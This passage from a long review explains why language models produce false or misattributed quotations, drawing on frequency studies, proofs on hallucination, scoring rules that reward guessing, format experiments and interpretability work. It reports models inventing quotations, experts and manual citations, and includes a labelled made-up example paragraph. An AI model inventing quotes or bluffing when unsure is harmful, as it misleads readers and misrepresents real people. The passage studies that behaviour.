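The training text might link the bridge to Varden, the imaginary mayor from the first section, 50 times as often as to Reck, the imaginary city engineer. A model asked what Reck said about the bridge may then give Varden's words under Reck's name. If it is shown Reck's remark and asked who said it, it may name Varden. Both errors should be more likely when a long question about the bridge mentions Reck only once. Varden's own remarks can also compete with each other, so a model asked about one speech may quote the mayor's best-known line from another.

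Overshadowing differs from simple rarity because it depends on how often one remark appears relative to another. Reck's remark could appear hundreds of times in the training text and still be overshadowed by one that appears thousands of times. Overshadowing also connects two of the proposed causes of false quotations, since a difference in frequency leads to a failure of binding.

Zhang and colleagues found some evidence that the rarer answer is often still in the model. They reduced the probability of whatever the model would have said without the distinguishing detail, which raised a Llama 2 model's accuracy on one test set from 21% to 47%. The multiple-choice results for academic authors also suggest that the rarer answer is often still there.

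The evidence is weaker for quotations. Zhang and colleagues tested the formula on short artificial sentences and invented facts, in models far smaller than the leading chatbots. The errors they measured were also real answers in the wrong place. These correspond to misattributed quotations, and overshadowing does not by itself explain a sentence that nobody ever said. A direct test on quotations would check whether the wrong names in AttriBench tend to belong to people more famous than the real authors.

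### What "frequency" counts

A model may have seen the speaker's name often, the remark often, or the two together often, and recall tests differ in which of these frequencies they measure. AttriBench's fame score counts the name alone. A paper's citation count is closer to a count of the title and authors together. Zhong and colleagues checked this by searching an open model's training text for each title alongside the first author's name. They found an average of 0.02 matches for the least-cited papers and 661 for the most cited.

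A book can be popular with readers and still be hard for models to attribute. Adewumi, Habib and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limitations of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, gave three open models 400-word passages from ten classic books and asked who wrote them. Mixtral 8x7B, the best of the three, was right for every passage they checked from *Pride and Prejudice* and *Great Expectations*. For three novels by Tobias Smollett, an 18th-century Scottish writer, it was right for only 10 to 29% of passages. Yet each of the Smollett novels had about twice as many downloads from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, as *Great Expectations*. In the published version, Adewumi, Habib and colleagues (2025) report that accuracy rises with the number of times Wikipedia mentions a book's title, but not with downloads. Unlike writing about a novel, downloading it adds nothing to a model's training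 text.

The next table sets out what the evidence so far would predict for quotations.

| Name | Remark | The two together | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | Common | Common | The right words and the right speaker, unless the popular pairing is itself false |
| Common | Rare | Rare | Invented or altered words when a user asks what the person said |
| Rare | Common | Rare | The remark credited to someone better known |
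| Rare | Rare | Rare | A guess or a refusal, whichever way the user asks |

How often a quotation appears with its speaker's name should matter most, because the model needs that pairing to get from one to the other. AttriBench's fame curve can't confirm this. Famous people's remarks appear with their names more often, but a famous name is also a better guess when the model does not recognise the words. The researchers counted pages that contain both the name and the quotation, but they used the counts to compare demographic groups. Comparing accuracy among equally famous authors whose quotations differ in that count would separate the effect of the pairing from the effect of fame.

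### Familiar names and unfamiliar words

The second row of that table suggests that the risk of a false quotation is greatest when the model readily recognises the name but recalls the remark poorly. The model associates a familiar name with topics, opinions and a way of speaking, which is enough to produce a plausible quotation. It might decline if the name is unfamiliar, a possibility that relates to experiments, covered later, on how models recognise names internally.

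When a model has to answer, the recall tests do not support the hypothesis that fame makes false quotations more likely. Academic authorship errors were most common for rarely cited papers, whose titles and authors the model is unlikely to know. In AttriBench, accuracy rose with fame. If fame does have this effect, it must be because models decline to answer much less often when they know the name. Neither test can show that, because in both the model has to supply the name.

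The effect of fame also depends on whether the error rate is a percentage of all requests or only of the quotations the model gives. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model declines 95% of requests for the words of obscure people and gets every remaining quotation wrong. For famous people, it declines 10% and gets 30% of the rest wrong. The model then gives a false quotation in 5% of requests about obscure people and 27% of requests about famous people. But a reader who sees one of its quotations should trust it less if it is attributed to an obscure person, because all of those are false, compared with 30% for famous people.

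A proper test would include both well-known and little-known speakers, with one widely printed and one rarely printed remark from each. Researchers would ask the model for the exact words, allow it to decline, and report false quotations both as a share of all requests and as a share of the quotations it gave.

The number of false quotations attributed to a person depends on how often users ask for that person's words, as well as on the model's error rate. If users request a president's words 10,000 times and the model invents a quotation 5% of the time, it produces 500 false quotations. For a local councillor with 20 requests and a 50% error rate, it produces 10. Famous people may therefore have a lower risk per request even though many of the published cases involve them. When asked about someone else, a model can also credit a famous person with a lesser-known speaker's remark, a mistake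 people were making long before chatbots existed.

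## The statistical argument: why rare facts lead to guesses

Recall tests show that models make more errors about rare facts, but they do not explain why a model answers when it has nothing to recall. One mathematical explanation is that a model that has learned to predict text well will also give some probability to false statements that resemble true ones. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved this for facts that follow no pattern. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the proof to questions and to models that can say "I don't know". They also suggested why later training does not remove the errors.

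The 2023 paper uses the example of a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. A good predictor should expect "sandwich" after "tuna". But if a model makes up sentences of this kind, nearly all of them will be false, because no rule determines what a particular person ate. Arithmetic is different because a model can learn the rules and work out an answer it has never seen. Most remarks are more like the lunch, because they can't be deduced from other facts about the speaker. For example, nobody could work out what Varden, the imaginary mayor, told her council about the bridge from other facts about her.

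### From writing statements to judging them

Kalai and colleagues compare writing with the easier task of judging whether a statement is valid. They assume that every plausible statement is either valid or an error, and that the training text contains only valid ones. They then imagine a test in which half the statements come from the training distribution and the other half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test. If |E| is the number of possible errors, a statement counts as "valid" when the model would write it with a probability above 1/|E|, and as an "error" otherwise. The paper proves that

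error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (share of the test misjudged) − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid statements and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is.

One of the two ways the model can misjudge a statement is to write a false one with a probability above the threshold of 1/|E|. Each false statement makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so this error is at least twice as common in the model's writing as in the test.

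The model may also give true statements too little probability. Suppose such statements make up 30% of the training text, and so 15% of the test. If the model is calibrated, about 30% of what it writes must also fall below the threshold. Nearly all of that 30% must be false, because there are only |V| true statements and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|.

Calibration usually means that stated probabilities match how often things happen, so it rains on 30% of the days for which a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain. The proof uses a weaker condition based on δ, the gap between the share of training text above the threshold and the share of the model's own output above it. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because when the gap is large, scaling some of the model's probabilities up or down would improve its predictions. A model that always answers "I don't know" never makes an error,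 but it predicts text very badly and has a large δ.

### Facts that appear only once

The bound becomes more concrete for what the paper calls arbitrary facts. Each question has one correct answer, picked at random from a set of options, and the answers to other questions give no clue to it. If the training text never answers a question, no learning method can tell the right option from the wrong ones.

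To estimate how common such questions are, Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing. The chance that the next item in a sample will be new is roughly the share of items so far that have appeared exactly once. They call this share the singleton rate, sr. With N training examples, and |E| now standing for the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, there is at least a 99% probability that

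error rate ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Suppose a training set contains 1,000 statements of who said what. Of these, 200 are about remarks that appear only once, and the other 800 are about 100 better-known remarks that appear eight times each. The singleton rate is 200/1,000, or 20%. As a rule of thumb, a base model trained on this set will give false answers to at least about 20% of questions, if each remark is asked about as often as it appears in the training text.

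With only 1,000 examples, the formal bound gives no useful minimum error rate, because the logarithmic term subtracts about 240 percentage points from the 20% singleton rate. With 100 million examples and the same singleton rate, the term subtracts only about 1.5 points, which leaves a minimum error rate of about 18.5% before the other two corrections.

N is the number of mentions, not the number of different remarks. If the set held 1,000 different remarks, with 200 mentioned once and 800 mentioned six times each, N would be 5,000 and the singleton rate would be only 4%.

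The bound still holds if the model gets all 200 rare remarks right. The paper describes a calibrated algorithm that memorises every answer in its training data, including those it has seen only once, and guesses only when a question is new. With a large training set, its error rate is still close to the singleton rate, because the number of rare remarks indicates how many others are missing from the training data. Real models can do worse than this algorithm because they cannot reproduce everything they have trained on.

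The 20% is also an average over the questions in the training text, so the error rate should be lower for someone who asks a chatbot only for famous lines and much higher for someone who asks about town councillors.

Kalai and Vempala argue that many facts can appear only once even in a collection the size of the web, because developers remove duplicates from their training text and because, in many kinds of data, the share of items that appear once stays about the same as the collection grows. They mention public meeting notes as a likely source of such facts. Varden's remark might appear only in the council's minutes.

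Kalai and Vempala's argument does not explain errors about facts that appear many times. Their example is references to books and articles, since even an uncited paper tends to be listed on several websites. GPT-4.1's garbling of the famous paper in Niimi's test therefore needs another explanation, such as overshadowing or the limited model capacity that Kalai and Vempala suggest.

They also find no statistical reason for a model to make errors about a text in its context, since software could compare the output with the source and discard whatever does not match. The argument therefore does not cover the false quotations that Rosenbaum says ChatGPT gives him from transcripts.

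### How many wrong wordings there are

The correction term 2/|E| shrinks as the number of plausible wrong answers, |E|, grows. A birthday has 364, so the term lowers the bound by only about half a percentage point. A quotation has far more. If a ten-word sentence had five plausible choices for each word, there would be nearly ten million versions, and the correction would be negligible.

By contrast, if a model has to name the speaker of a given remark and only ten wrong names are plausible, the correction is 20 percentage points, which cancels the bound in the example. The theory therefore explains much more about invented words than about misattribution.

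However, real quotations do not fully fit its assumptions. The proof for arbitrary facts treats every possible answer as equally likely beforehand and allows only one way of writing each fact. A model that has learned Varden's opinions and style can rule out most sentences. Kalai and Vempala's version allows some answers to be likelier than others, but they exclude people who eat the same lunch every day, because a model can learn the habit. A politician who ends every speech with the same slogan is a similar exception. For ordinary remarks, learning a speaker's style helps a model write something plausible but seldom gives it the exact words.

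The argument is strongest under the stylebook's rule that the wording must be exact. If a close paraphrase also counts as valid, each question has many valid answers, and the model is more likely to give one.

### Why grading rewards guessing

The bound applies to base models, but people mostly use chatbots that have had further training. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI results showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on a multiple-choice test before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. A model that doesn't have to be calibrated can avoid errors by declining to answer. Despite the title of their paper, Kalai and Vempala warn against concluding that hallucination is inevitable. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper, also says it is not inevitable, because models can abstain when they are uncertain.

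Kalai and colleagues attribute the guesses that remain to the way developers test models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining to answer. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model rates answers from 1 to 10, and its instructions may lead it to rate an admission of ignorance below a fair answer that contains invented details.

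Adding a search tool does not change the incentive, because a guess still scores better than nothing when the search fails.

The incentive would reach a model through its developers, who may prefer training methods that raise its benchmark scores. This is plausible, but the paper does not test it by comparing models trained under different grading rules.

This explanation also fits quotations less neatly. A random guess at a birthday is right once in 365 attempts, but a guess at a 20-word remark is almost never right, so it would gain almost nothing on a test that required the exact words. The habit of guessing would have to spread to requests for quotations from short questions, where it raises scores. Lenient grading could encourage this. Language models help to grade four of the ten benchmarks, and Kalai and colleagues note that they may sometimes mark a bluff as correct.

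### A penalty for wrong answers

The paper's remedy is to take points off for errors and tell the model how many. The instructions would state a confidence threshold t. A right answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1−t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1−t)

This is above zero only when p(1−t) is greater than (1−p)t, or p > t. To get the highest score, a model should therefore answer when its confidence is above the threshold and decline when it is below.

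For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. The paper gives 2, but under its formula that is the penalty for a threshold of two-thirds. At 80% confidence, the expected score for answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points. At 70%, it is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so the model should decline.

Suppose a user asks what Varden said, and a model is 90% sure of the gist but only 30% sure of the wording. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3, an exact quotation has an expected score of 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8. If the scorer also accepts an accurate indirect report, the expected score for that is 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6, so the best answer is to report what Varden said without quotation marks. If the scorer checked only the gist, the model would have no reason to leave out the quotation marks.

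Some school exams already take off points for wrong answers, though not always enough to stop students from guessing. A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten who sets zoology exams takes off 0.3 points for each one, so by the formula a guess is worthwhile at any confidence above 23%.

Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to adopt such penalties because they expect developers to focus more on those than on specialised hallucination tests. Some users may need a more cautious model than others, and stating the threshold in the instructions lets one model adapt to both. It also lets testers check whether the model's error rate falls as the threshold rises. The formula assumes that a model can estimate how likely its answer is to be right. A later section covers experiments on whether training can teach models to decline reliably.

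### Guesses made without shame

Scott Alexander uses a similar argument to object to the word "hallucination". In *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, a March 2026 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he recalls guessing on multiple-choice tests at school. He would have been too embarrassed to make up a whole essay, such as one mentioning a book by an invented historian called John Smith, even though it had a tiny chance of earning a mark. A language model has no such embarrassment, so it writes the essay. On this view, a false quotation is the model's best guess, not a false perception.

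Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* treats answers that vary like this as a sign of confabulation.

The same check might help with quotations. A model that attributes a different remark to Varden each time is probably guessing, while one that keeps repeating the same false remark may have learned a misquotation from its training text. The proofs don't cover this second source of error because they assume that the training text is all true, though Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that models also repeat falsehoods from their training text.

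During pretraining, a model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens instead of picking one answer. The less probability it gave to the token that came next, the larger its penalty, so its best policy is to give probabilities that match its uncertainty. Alexander's claim that training rewards right guesses and does not punish wrong ones is therefore wrong about pretraining, as one of his readers points out.

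In the made-up library story from the first section, the 20% probability that the model gave to "Closing" reasonably reflected uncertainty about how Oldfield's sentence would begin. Drawing one word after another then produced a single sentence that sounded certain. Alexander's comparison with a school test fits the grading of finished answers much better than it fits pretraining.

He also argues that models know they are guessing, because researchers have found internal activity related to deception when a model makes something up. Another reader replies that people's brain activity can differ between true and false memories even when they are equally convinced of both, so an internal difference alone doesn't show that a model knows its answer is false. This reader prefers "confabulation", but "guess" describes how the answer arises without requiring a view on what the model knows.

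### Why the guess is a quotation

A guess usually takes a form that fits the question. In *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture by Kalai, Horokh and Rizzo (2026) give the example of asking Claude Sonnet 4 what "PGGB" stands for. Its suggestions included "Post Graduate Guidance Bureau", which matches the letters but does not exist. Similarly, a sentence in quotation marks fits a request for Varden's exact words.

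In the library story, however, the user asked for a short news report, not for Oldfield's words, and the model could have written a good one without quoting anybody. The proof for arbitrary facts covers questions with one correct answer, but countless different reports would have satisfied this request. Kalai and colleagues suggest handling open-ended requests by counting any response with at least one falsehood as an error. That lets a scorer mark the story as wrong, but it does not explain why the model gave an opening quotation mark a probability of 60% when it had no remark to quote.

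## Prompt and format experiments: how a kind of text calls for a quotation

Genre could explain why a model adds a quotation that nobody asked for. News reports, speeches, memoirs and round-ups of expert opinion all have regular places for quoted speech. A model trained on many of them learns a genre template, a pattern that makes a quotation likely at those points whether or not the model has a real one to use.

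Suppose a user asks for a news report and supplies these facts: on Tuesday the council voted 7–2 to close the Mill Street bridge for eight months, inspectors had found rust in its supports, and the mayor is Ilse Varden. A model might write this made-up paragraph:

> The city council voted 7–2 on Tuesday to close the Mill Street bridge for eight months after inspectors found rust in its supports. "We would rather explain a detour than a collapse," said Mayor Ilse Varden. Shop owners on the east bank said they feared losing customers.

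The first sentence uses nearly all the facts the user gave. News reports often continue with a reaction from someone in charge, and Varden is the only official the user named. "Said" is the standard verb. The quotation is short and contains a neat contrast, like many remarks that reporters choose to print. The last sentence gives the usual reply from people who stand to lose. The user supplied neither reaction. Varden's words come before her name, as quotations often do in the news, so the model may produce a good line first and then attribute it to the most likely speaker.

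Council minutes of the same vote might quote nobody. A direct test of genre's effect would ask a model for a news report, minutes and an encyclopedia entry about the same speaker and facts, then count the quotations in each and how many have a source. The available studies vary the format, the task or the tone instead, so their evidence about genre is indirect.

### Quotations in AI-written news

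False claims are common in news that appears to be AI-written, but nobody has measured how many of them are quotations. For *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), Russell, Karpinska and colleagues ran an AI detector on about 186,000 articles from the summer of 2025, and it flagged 9% as partly or fully AI-generated. The team checked 200 articles by hand and found false claims in 41 of the 100 labelled AI-generated and 5 of the 100 labelled human-written. They list fabricated quotes among the typical errors but do not count them separately.

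One example is a Suncoast News report of a Board of Commissioners meeting. Most of its quotations do not appear in the transcript, although many resemble things people said at the meeting. The writer or the tool probably turned some account of the meeting into direct speech, as happened in several of the newsroom cases.

The team also ran the detector on individual quotations of roughly 50 words or more. It is unreliable on short passages, so this analysis leaves out one-liners like Varden's. Among articles with quotations that long, the detector flagged at least one quotation as AI-written in 24% of the AI-flagged articles and 3% of the others. The flagged quotations may still be real, because officials also use chatbots to write their statements.

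### Forms with no place for "unknown"

Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, kept the question fixed and changed only the format of the answer. Thirteen models read social-media posts and described how people had reacted. They saw how many likes and replies each post had but not the text of the replies, so any definite answer was invented. The models answered either in prose or by filling in a form. One version of the form accepted "insufficient evidence" or an empty field, while the other required a sentiment, a list of themes and a representative quote.

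| Model | Invented answers in prose | Form with a way out | Form with required answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% (always refused) |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 almost never invented a reaction until it was given the required form, and then it always did, even when explicitly told not to infer sentiment. The form had little room to raise the rate for most other models, because eight of the nine open-weight models already invented reactions in more than 80% of their prose answers.

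Usman's second test bears more directly on quotations, and its results go against a simple version of the genre explanation, because none of the four models invented a quote when a form had a place labelled for one. The form asked for a customer's sentiment, main complaints and a representative quote from a support call that nobody had transcribed. GPT-5.5 chose a sentiment in all 20 trials but never made up the quote, writing that none was available. (This count contradicts the paper's abstract, which says that the model "quotes customers it never heard".) The three Claude models declined to fill in the form.

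Smaller models did worse. When software forced five of them to complete the form about social-media posts, they filled in the field for a representative reaction in all of about 200 trials, although it could be left empty. By contrast, *Unveiling the Potential of Diffusion Large Language Model in Controllable Generation* (2025) reports that a "null" option substantially reduced invented content in diffusion models, which fill in many parts of a text at once instead of writing from left to right.

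Usman's explanation for GPT-5.5 is that a text field has room for a disclaimer, while a fixed list of sentiments does not. A news report also has room for one, such as a line saying that the mayor did not respond to a request for comment, but that line would also be false if nobody had asked her. A field labelled as a quote from a phone call also makes it obvious that the model needs a record of the call, whereas a half-written news story gives no warning that clear.

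### Asking for quotations

Microsoft's Copilot invented quotations when researchers asked for them as part of a finished report. In *Frankenstein, thematic analysis and generative artificial intelligence*, Jowsey, Stapleton and colleagues (2025) describe giving it five health research datasets in September 2024. They asked for four to eight themes, each supported by participants' quotes, in no more than 800 words. On average, Copilot fabricated 57.5% of its quotes, copied 36% exactly and changed the wording of the rest. The fabrication rate varied widely between datasets, with a standard deviation of 44.5 percentage points. A later *Correction* replaced the supplementary list of quotes and the accuracy chart, but not these averages.

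The same method also classified 14.8% of the quotes in the original human-written papers as fabricated. Some of those quotes may be genuine, because one research team had published only 15 of its 54 interviews.

*Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?* (2025) responds by testing a different procedure on one of the same datasets. Its author had a model label the material first and attach a quote to each label, which produced 273 quotes. The author checked 21 of them and found every one verbatim in the data. A model asked for quotations can therefore supply real ones. A model that selects quotes as it works through a text can copy them, but one writing a short report may reach a point that calls for a quote without having found a suitable one. Copilot also took most of its material from the first two or three pages, so it may not have had the rest in its context. Because the two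 studies also used different software, it is hard to say how much the procedure mattered.

Neither study tested how many errors would disappear if the model gave the same report in indirect speech. Asking for exact words also doesn't guarantee them. In *Evaluating Microsoft Copilot in Qualitative Health Research*, the method called for verbatim passages from six interviews, but Copilot rephrased some of them.

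### After the opening quotation mark

Once the model had opened a quotation from Oldfield in the library story, it could have avoided inventing the words only by breaking off and writing that it had none to quote. Published news stories almost never break off this way.

Experiments on factual questions show how early text can lead a model into later errors. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) used questions that ChatGPT and GPT-4 often answered wrongly, and the models then defended their answers with further false claims. When asked separately, ChatGPT could identify 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 87%. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) attributes this snowballing to models conditioning on their own earlier output, and finds that it happens faster in larger models.

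The length of an answer matters too. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025), almost all models were more accurate when asked for one fact at a time than for several together, and a run of errors lowered their accuracy on the next fact. One possible reason, suggested in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025), is that a model uses its most reliable knowledge first and has to add less certain details as the answer grows. A long profile with places for five quotations might then begin with the subject's most famous line and end with invented ones. None of these four papers tested quotations, so this remains a prediction.

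### Writing in someone else's voice

Changing the tone of a prompt has only a small effect on accuracy when the model knows the answer. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, chose questions that a model had answered correctly six times out of six, then asked them again with different introductions. Some introductions called for accuracy, and others adopted a persona, such as a hesitant speaker. The models got between 4 and 14% of these questions wrong, and personas raised the error rate by at most about 3 percentage points compared with ordinary prompts. But the personas were not named people, and the answers were only a few words long.

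A closer case of imitation is a book that Heather Renze, a technology executive and author, drafted with ChatGPT in 2025. It has 366 daily entries, written in the first person as Renze. The model received a template, two sample days containing some personal facts, and a list of quotations, one for each day. It built an anecdote and a lesson around each quotation. In July 2026 an AI auditor compared the anecdotes with Renze's memoirs, other writing and talks. Renze (2026), in *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir*, reports these results:

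| Verdict | Meaning | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | The record supports the specific scene | 12 | 3.3% |
| Weak | A real person or setting, but an unsupported scene | 227 | 62.0% |
| Unverified | Nothing in the record matches | 108 | 29.5% |
| Contradicted | The record shows that a claim is false | 19 | 5.2% |

The contradicted entries include a trip with children Renze does not have and voyages across oceans she never sailed. The template required a personal story every day, but the prompts contained very few. This fits the genre explanation, but only for anecdotes, because the prompt already included the day's quotation. Some anecdotes also quote people from Renze's life, but the auditor judged each scene as a whole and did not count invented remarks.

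The audit covers one person's life, and an AI assigned the labels. Two other AI raters each rechecked 60 entries. They agreed with the first auditor on whether an entry was verified in 95% and 98% of cases, respectively, but on the exact verdict in only 63% and 82%. AI raters can also make the same mistakes. An unverified scene may have happened without anyone recording it, so only the 5.2% are known to contain false claims.

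Newer models did no better with the same inputs. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 each rewrote 60 of the entries, and none of the 120 rewrites passed. When GPT-5.4 also received excerpts from Renze's writing and an instruction not to invent events, 10 of 60 passed. Nobody tried the same template in the third person, so the audit cannot separate the effect of writing as Renze from the effect of having to supply an anecdote. For entries without a documented story, Renze's remedy is to keep the lesson and drop the anecdote, so the model no longer has to supply one.

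### An invented line from a manual

Technical writing can also call for quotations, such as a line from a manual to support a claim. Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, gave 17 open-weight models 270 impossible programming requests, such as using a software package that does not exist. The models produced ungrounded code or claims in 54% of their responses. One request relied on a false assumption about how Intel-type processors write to memory. OpenAI's gpt-oss 120B supported the assumption with an invented quotation from the Intel manual, saying that such a write "is guaranteed to be atomic", and then wrote a program that relied on it.

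The user had asked only for code. Programmers often justify a risky design by citing the manufacturer's manual, so the quotation suits this kind of text, just as Varden's line suits a news report. In another response, the same model described a fictional algorithm in the style of a research paper and credited it to both real and invented authors.

Dasu and colleagues also compared different wordings of the requests. The rate of invention was 64% for requests for internal documentation, 44% for casual questions and 43% for requests from someone learning the language. Documentation is a genre, so this seems to support the explanation. However, each request appeared in only one wording, so the tasks differed between groups, although the order stayed the same after the team adjusted for the type of task. The team suggests that models comply more readily when a task sounds like settled, routine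 work. The figures cover all kinds of invention, with no separate rate for quotations.

### When the expert is invented too

News stories about technology often quote an outside expert, so a model writing one may have to supply both a name and a remark. In September 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, reported that the site WinBuzzer had published made-up quotations from two real EFF employees, Corynne McSherry and Eva Galperin, with links to articles that neither had written. The site's editor blamed AI tools. The Arabian Post had also quoted a "Linh Nguyen" from EFF, whom nobody there could remember.

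In June 2026 EFF listed five more imaginary experts, all quoted within two months on News-USA Today. The site quoted an imaginary executive director as well after EFF contacted it. AI is probably the cause, but the site has not explained how it produces its articles. Techdirt republished the list with links whose addresses show the subjects of the stories. One is about police cameras, an obvious topic for EFF, but others are about a man missing in Japan and a 3D model of a video-game character, and a reporter would probably have little reason to call a digital rights group about those. A template that requires an expert in every story would explain the quotations, though EFF was looking only for its own name, so the stories may not be typical of the site.

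Only the organisation was real in the Linh Nguyen case, but Emily Bell is a real expert whose name and job suited the subject of the false quotations. Vandermeersch's newsletter also misquoted her. In Columbia Journalism Review's *when the pink slime researchers become the pink slime*, her colleagues found several sites crediting her with remarks she never made about Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia. Some correctly identified her as director of the Tow Center.

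Genre alone does not explain why EFF appears so often. WinBuzzer's editor wrote that his tools usually did not invent quotations but did so "in the particular case of the EFF". This is one person's impression, but if he is right, something about the organisation must have made the difference, because the kind of article was the same throughout. The false quotations attributed to McSherry and Galperin both contained the phrase "get-out-of-jail-free card". The tool may have associated that phrase with EFF's views in general and attached it to whichever employee the story named.

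## Inside the model: how names are linked to statements

WinBuzzer's tools attributed the same phrase to two EFF employees, which suggests that neither name was strongly linked to the words. A model may have stored such a link in its weights during training, or it may have to work it out from the text in its context. Researchers have studied both cases by changing a network's internal activity and checking how its answer changes.

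### What happens to a name inside the network

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, its running state, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer adds two things to the state:

new state = old state + attention + feed-forward

Attention copies information from earlier tokens into each token's state, and the feed-forward part transforms each state separately. After the last layer, the final token's state determines the probabilities for the next token. Because attention only copies from earlier tokens, the state at a name contains no information from the words after it.

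Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for where the language model GPT-2 XL recalls a fact. Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", the model continues with "Seattle". The team added random noise to the tokens of the name, which lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points over 1,000 facts. They then repeated the noisy run, each time restoring the original state of one token at one layer. Restoring the last token of the name at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points, nearly half the loss. Most of this effect came from the feed-forward parts of the middle layers.

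Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced the rest of the process in GPT-2 and a larger model, GPT-J. It has three steps:

1. As the name passes through the layers, the state at its last token fills with related information. For the American football player Joe Montana, that state pointed to words such as "NFL" and "quarterback".
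2. The rest of the prompt, such as "is owned by", tells the final token what kind of answer to give.
3. Attention at the final token reads the matching answer out of the name's state. When the team blocked the final token from reading the name in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%.

If a user asks for a quotation from Maren Oldfield, the imaginary library campaigner, the model's internal state at "Oldfield" would probably encode associations with libraries, councils and closures. Those associations are enough for the model to choose a topic and some vocabulary, but not to reproduce a particular sentence word for word. A model with only such associations might write something like the false passage credited to Lisa Feldman Barrett, which kept the verb "construct" from her theory.

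This is an extrapolation, because Geva and colleagues studied only the first token of the answer, and only on prompts that the models completed correctly. To reproduce a quotation, a model has to get 20 or 30 tokens right in a row.

### Why a link may work in only one direction

A model can learn to recall a fact when given a name and still be unable to recall the name when given the fact. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) showed this with invented people, such as Daphne Barrington, director of "A Journey Through Time". They fine-tuned GPT-3 on 30 such facts in each order, with 30 paraphrases of each, and then tested it in both directions.

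| Order in training | Accuracy in the same order | Accuracy in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When the question reversed the order, the right name was no more probable than a random one. Larger models, more data and extra examples in both orders did not help.

The cause is next-token prediction. Training on a text that reads "Varden said", followed by her remark, makes the remark more likely after her name but does not train the model to produce "Varden" after the remark. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves, under simplifying assumptions, that the weights that would hold the reverse link stay at zero. The experiments in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) rule out another explanation, that models do not understand how a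 relation corresponds to its inverse. Training on both orders made accuracy nearly equal in the two directions.

Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, note that the problem persists even after training on trillions of tokens, because most facts are rare. A rare fact may appear in only one order. They propose training on every text twice, the second time backwards but with names kept intact. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found that such methods work only if training makes the model predict the missing name. Even then, models seem to store the two directions as separate entries.

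Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on real people. It could name the parents of 1,000 celebrities 79% of the time. When the team asked for the children of the parents it had named, it gave the celebrity in only 33% of cases, even with ten attempts at each question. Starting from pairs that GPT-4 already knew in one direction exaggerates the gap somewhat, but earlier Llama models showed the same pattern. When the statement is in the context, models reverse it easily.

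The order of quotation and speaker in the training text may therefore matter. News reports and collections of famous sayings often give the words before the speaker's name, which trains a model to name the speaker. A transcript trains it to produce the words, because the name comes first. If Varden's name only ever follows her remark, "We will repair the bridge before we build another road," a model might learn to attribute the remark to her but not to supply it when a user asks what she said.

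None of these studies tested quotations, and an article usually mentions a speaker several times, so the effect may be weaker for quotations than for invented facts. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) warns that swapping the two halves of a statement does not always give a valid reverse question. "Who said this?" normally has one right answer, but "What did Varden say?" has one for every remark she has made, so a model may do worse on the second question simply because it is harder.

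### How a model keeps speakers apart in a supplied text

When a user pastes in a transcript of a new meeting, the model's weights hold no link between the speakers and their remarks, so the model has to build those links as it processes the text. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) studied this by giving models short passages that said Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, then asking which city each person lived in. They found that a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model adds a matching pattern of activity to each name and its country, like putting the same coloured sticker on both. They call this pattern a binding identifier.

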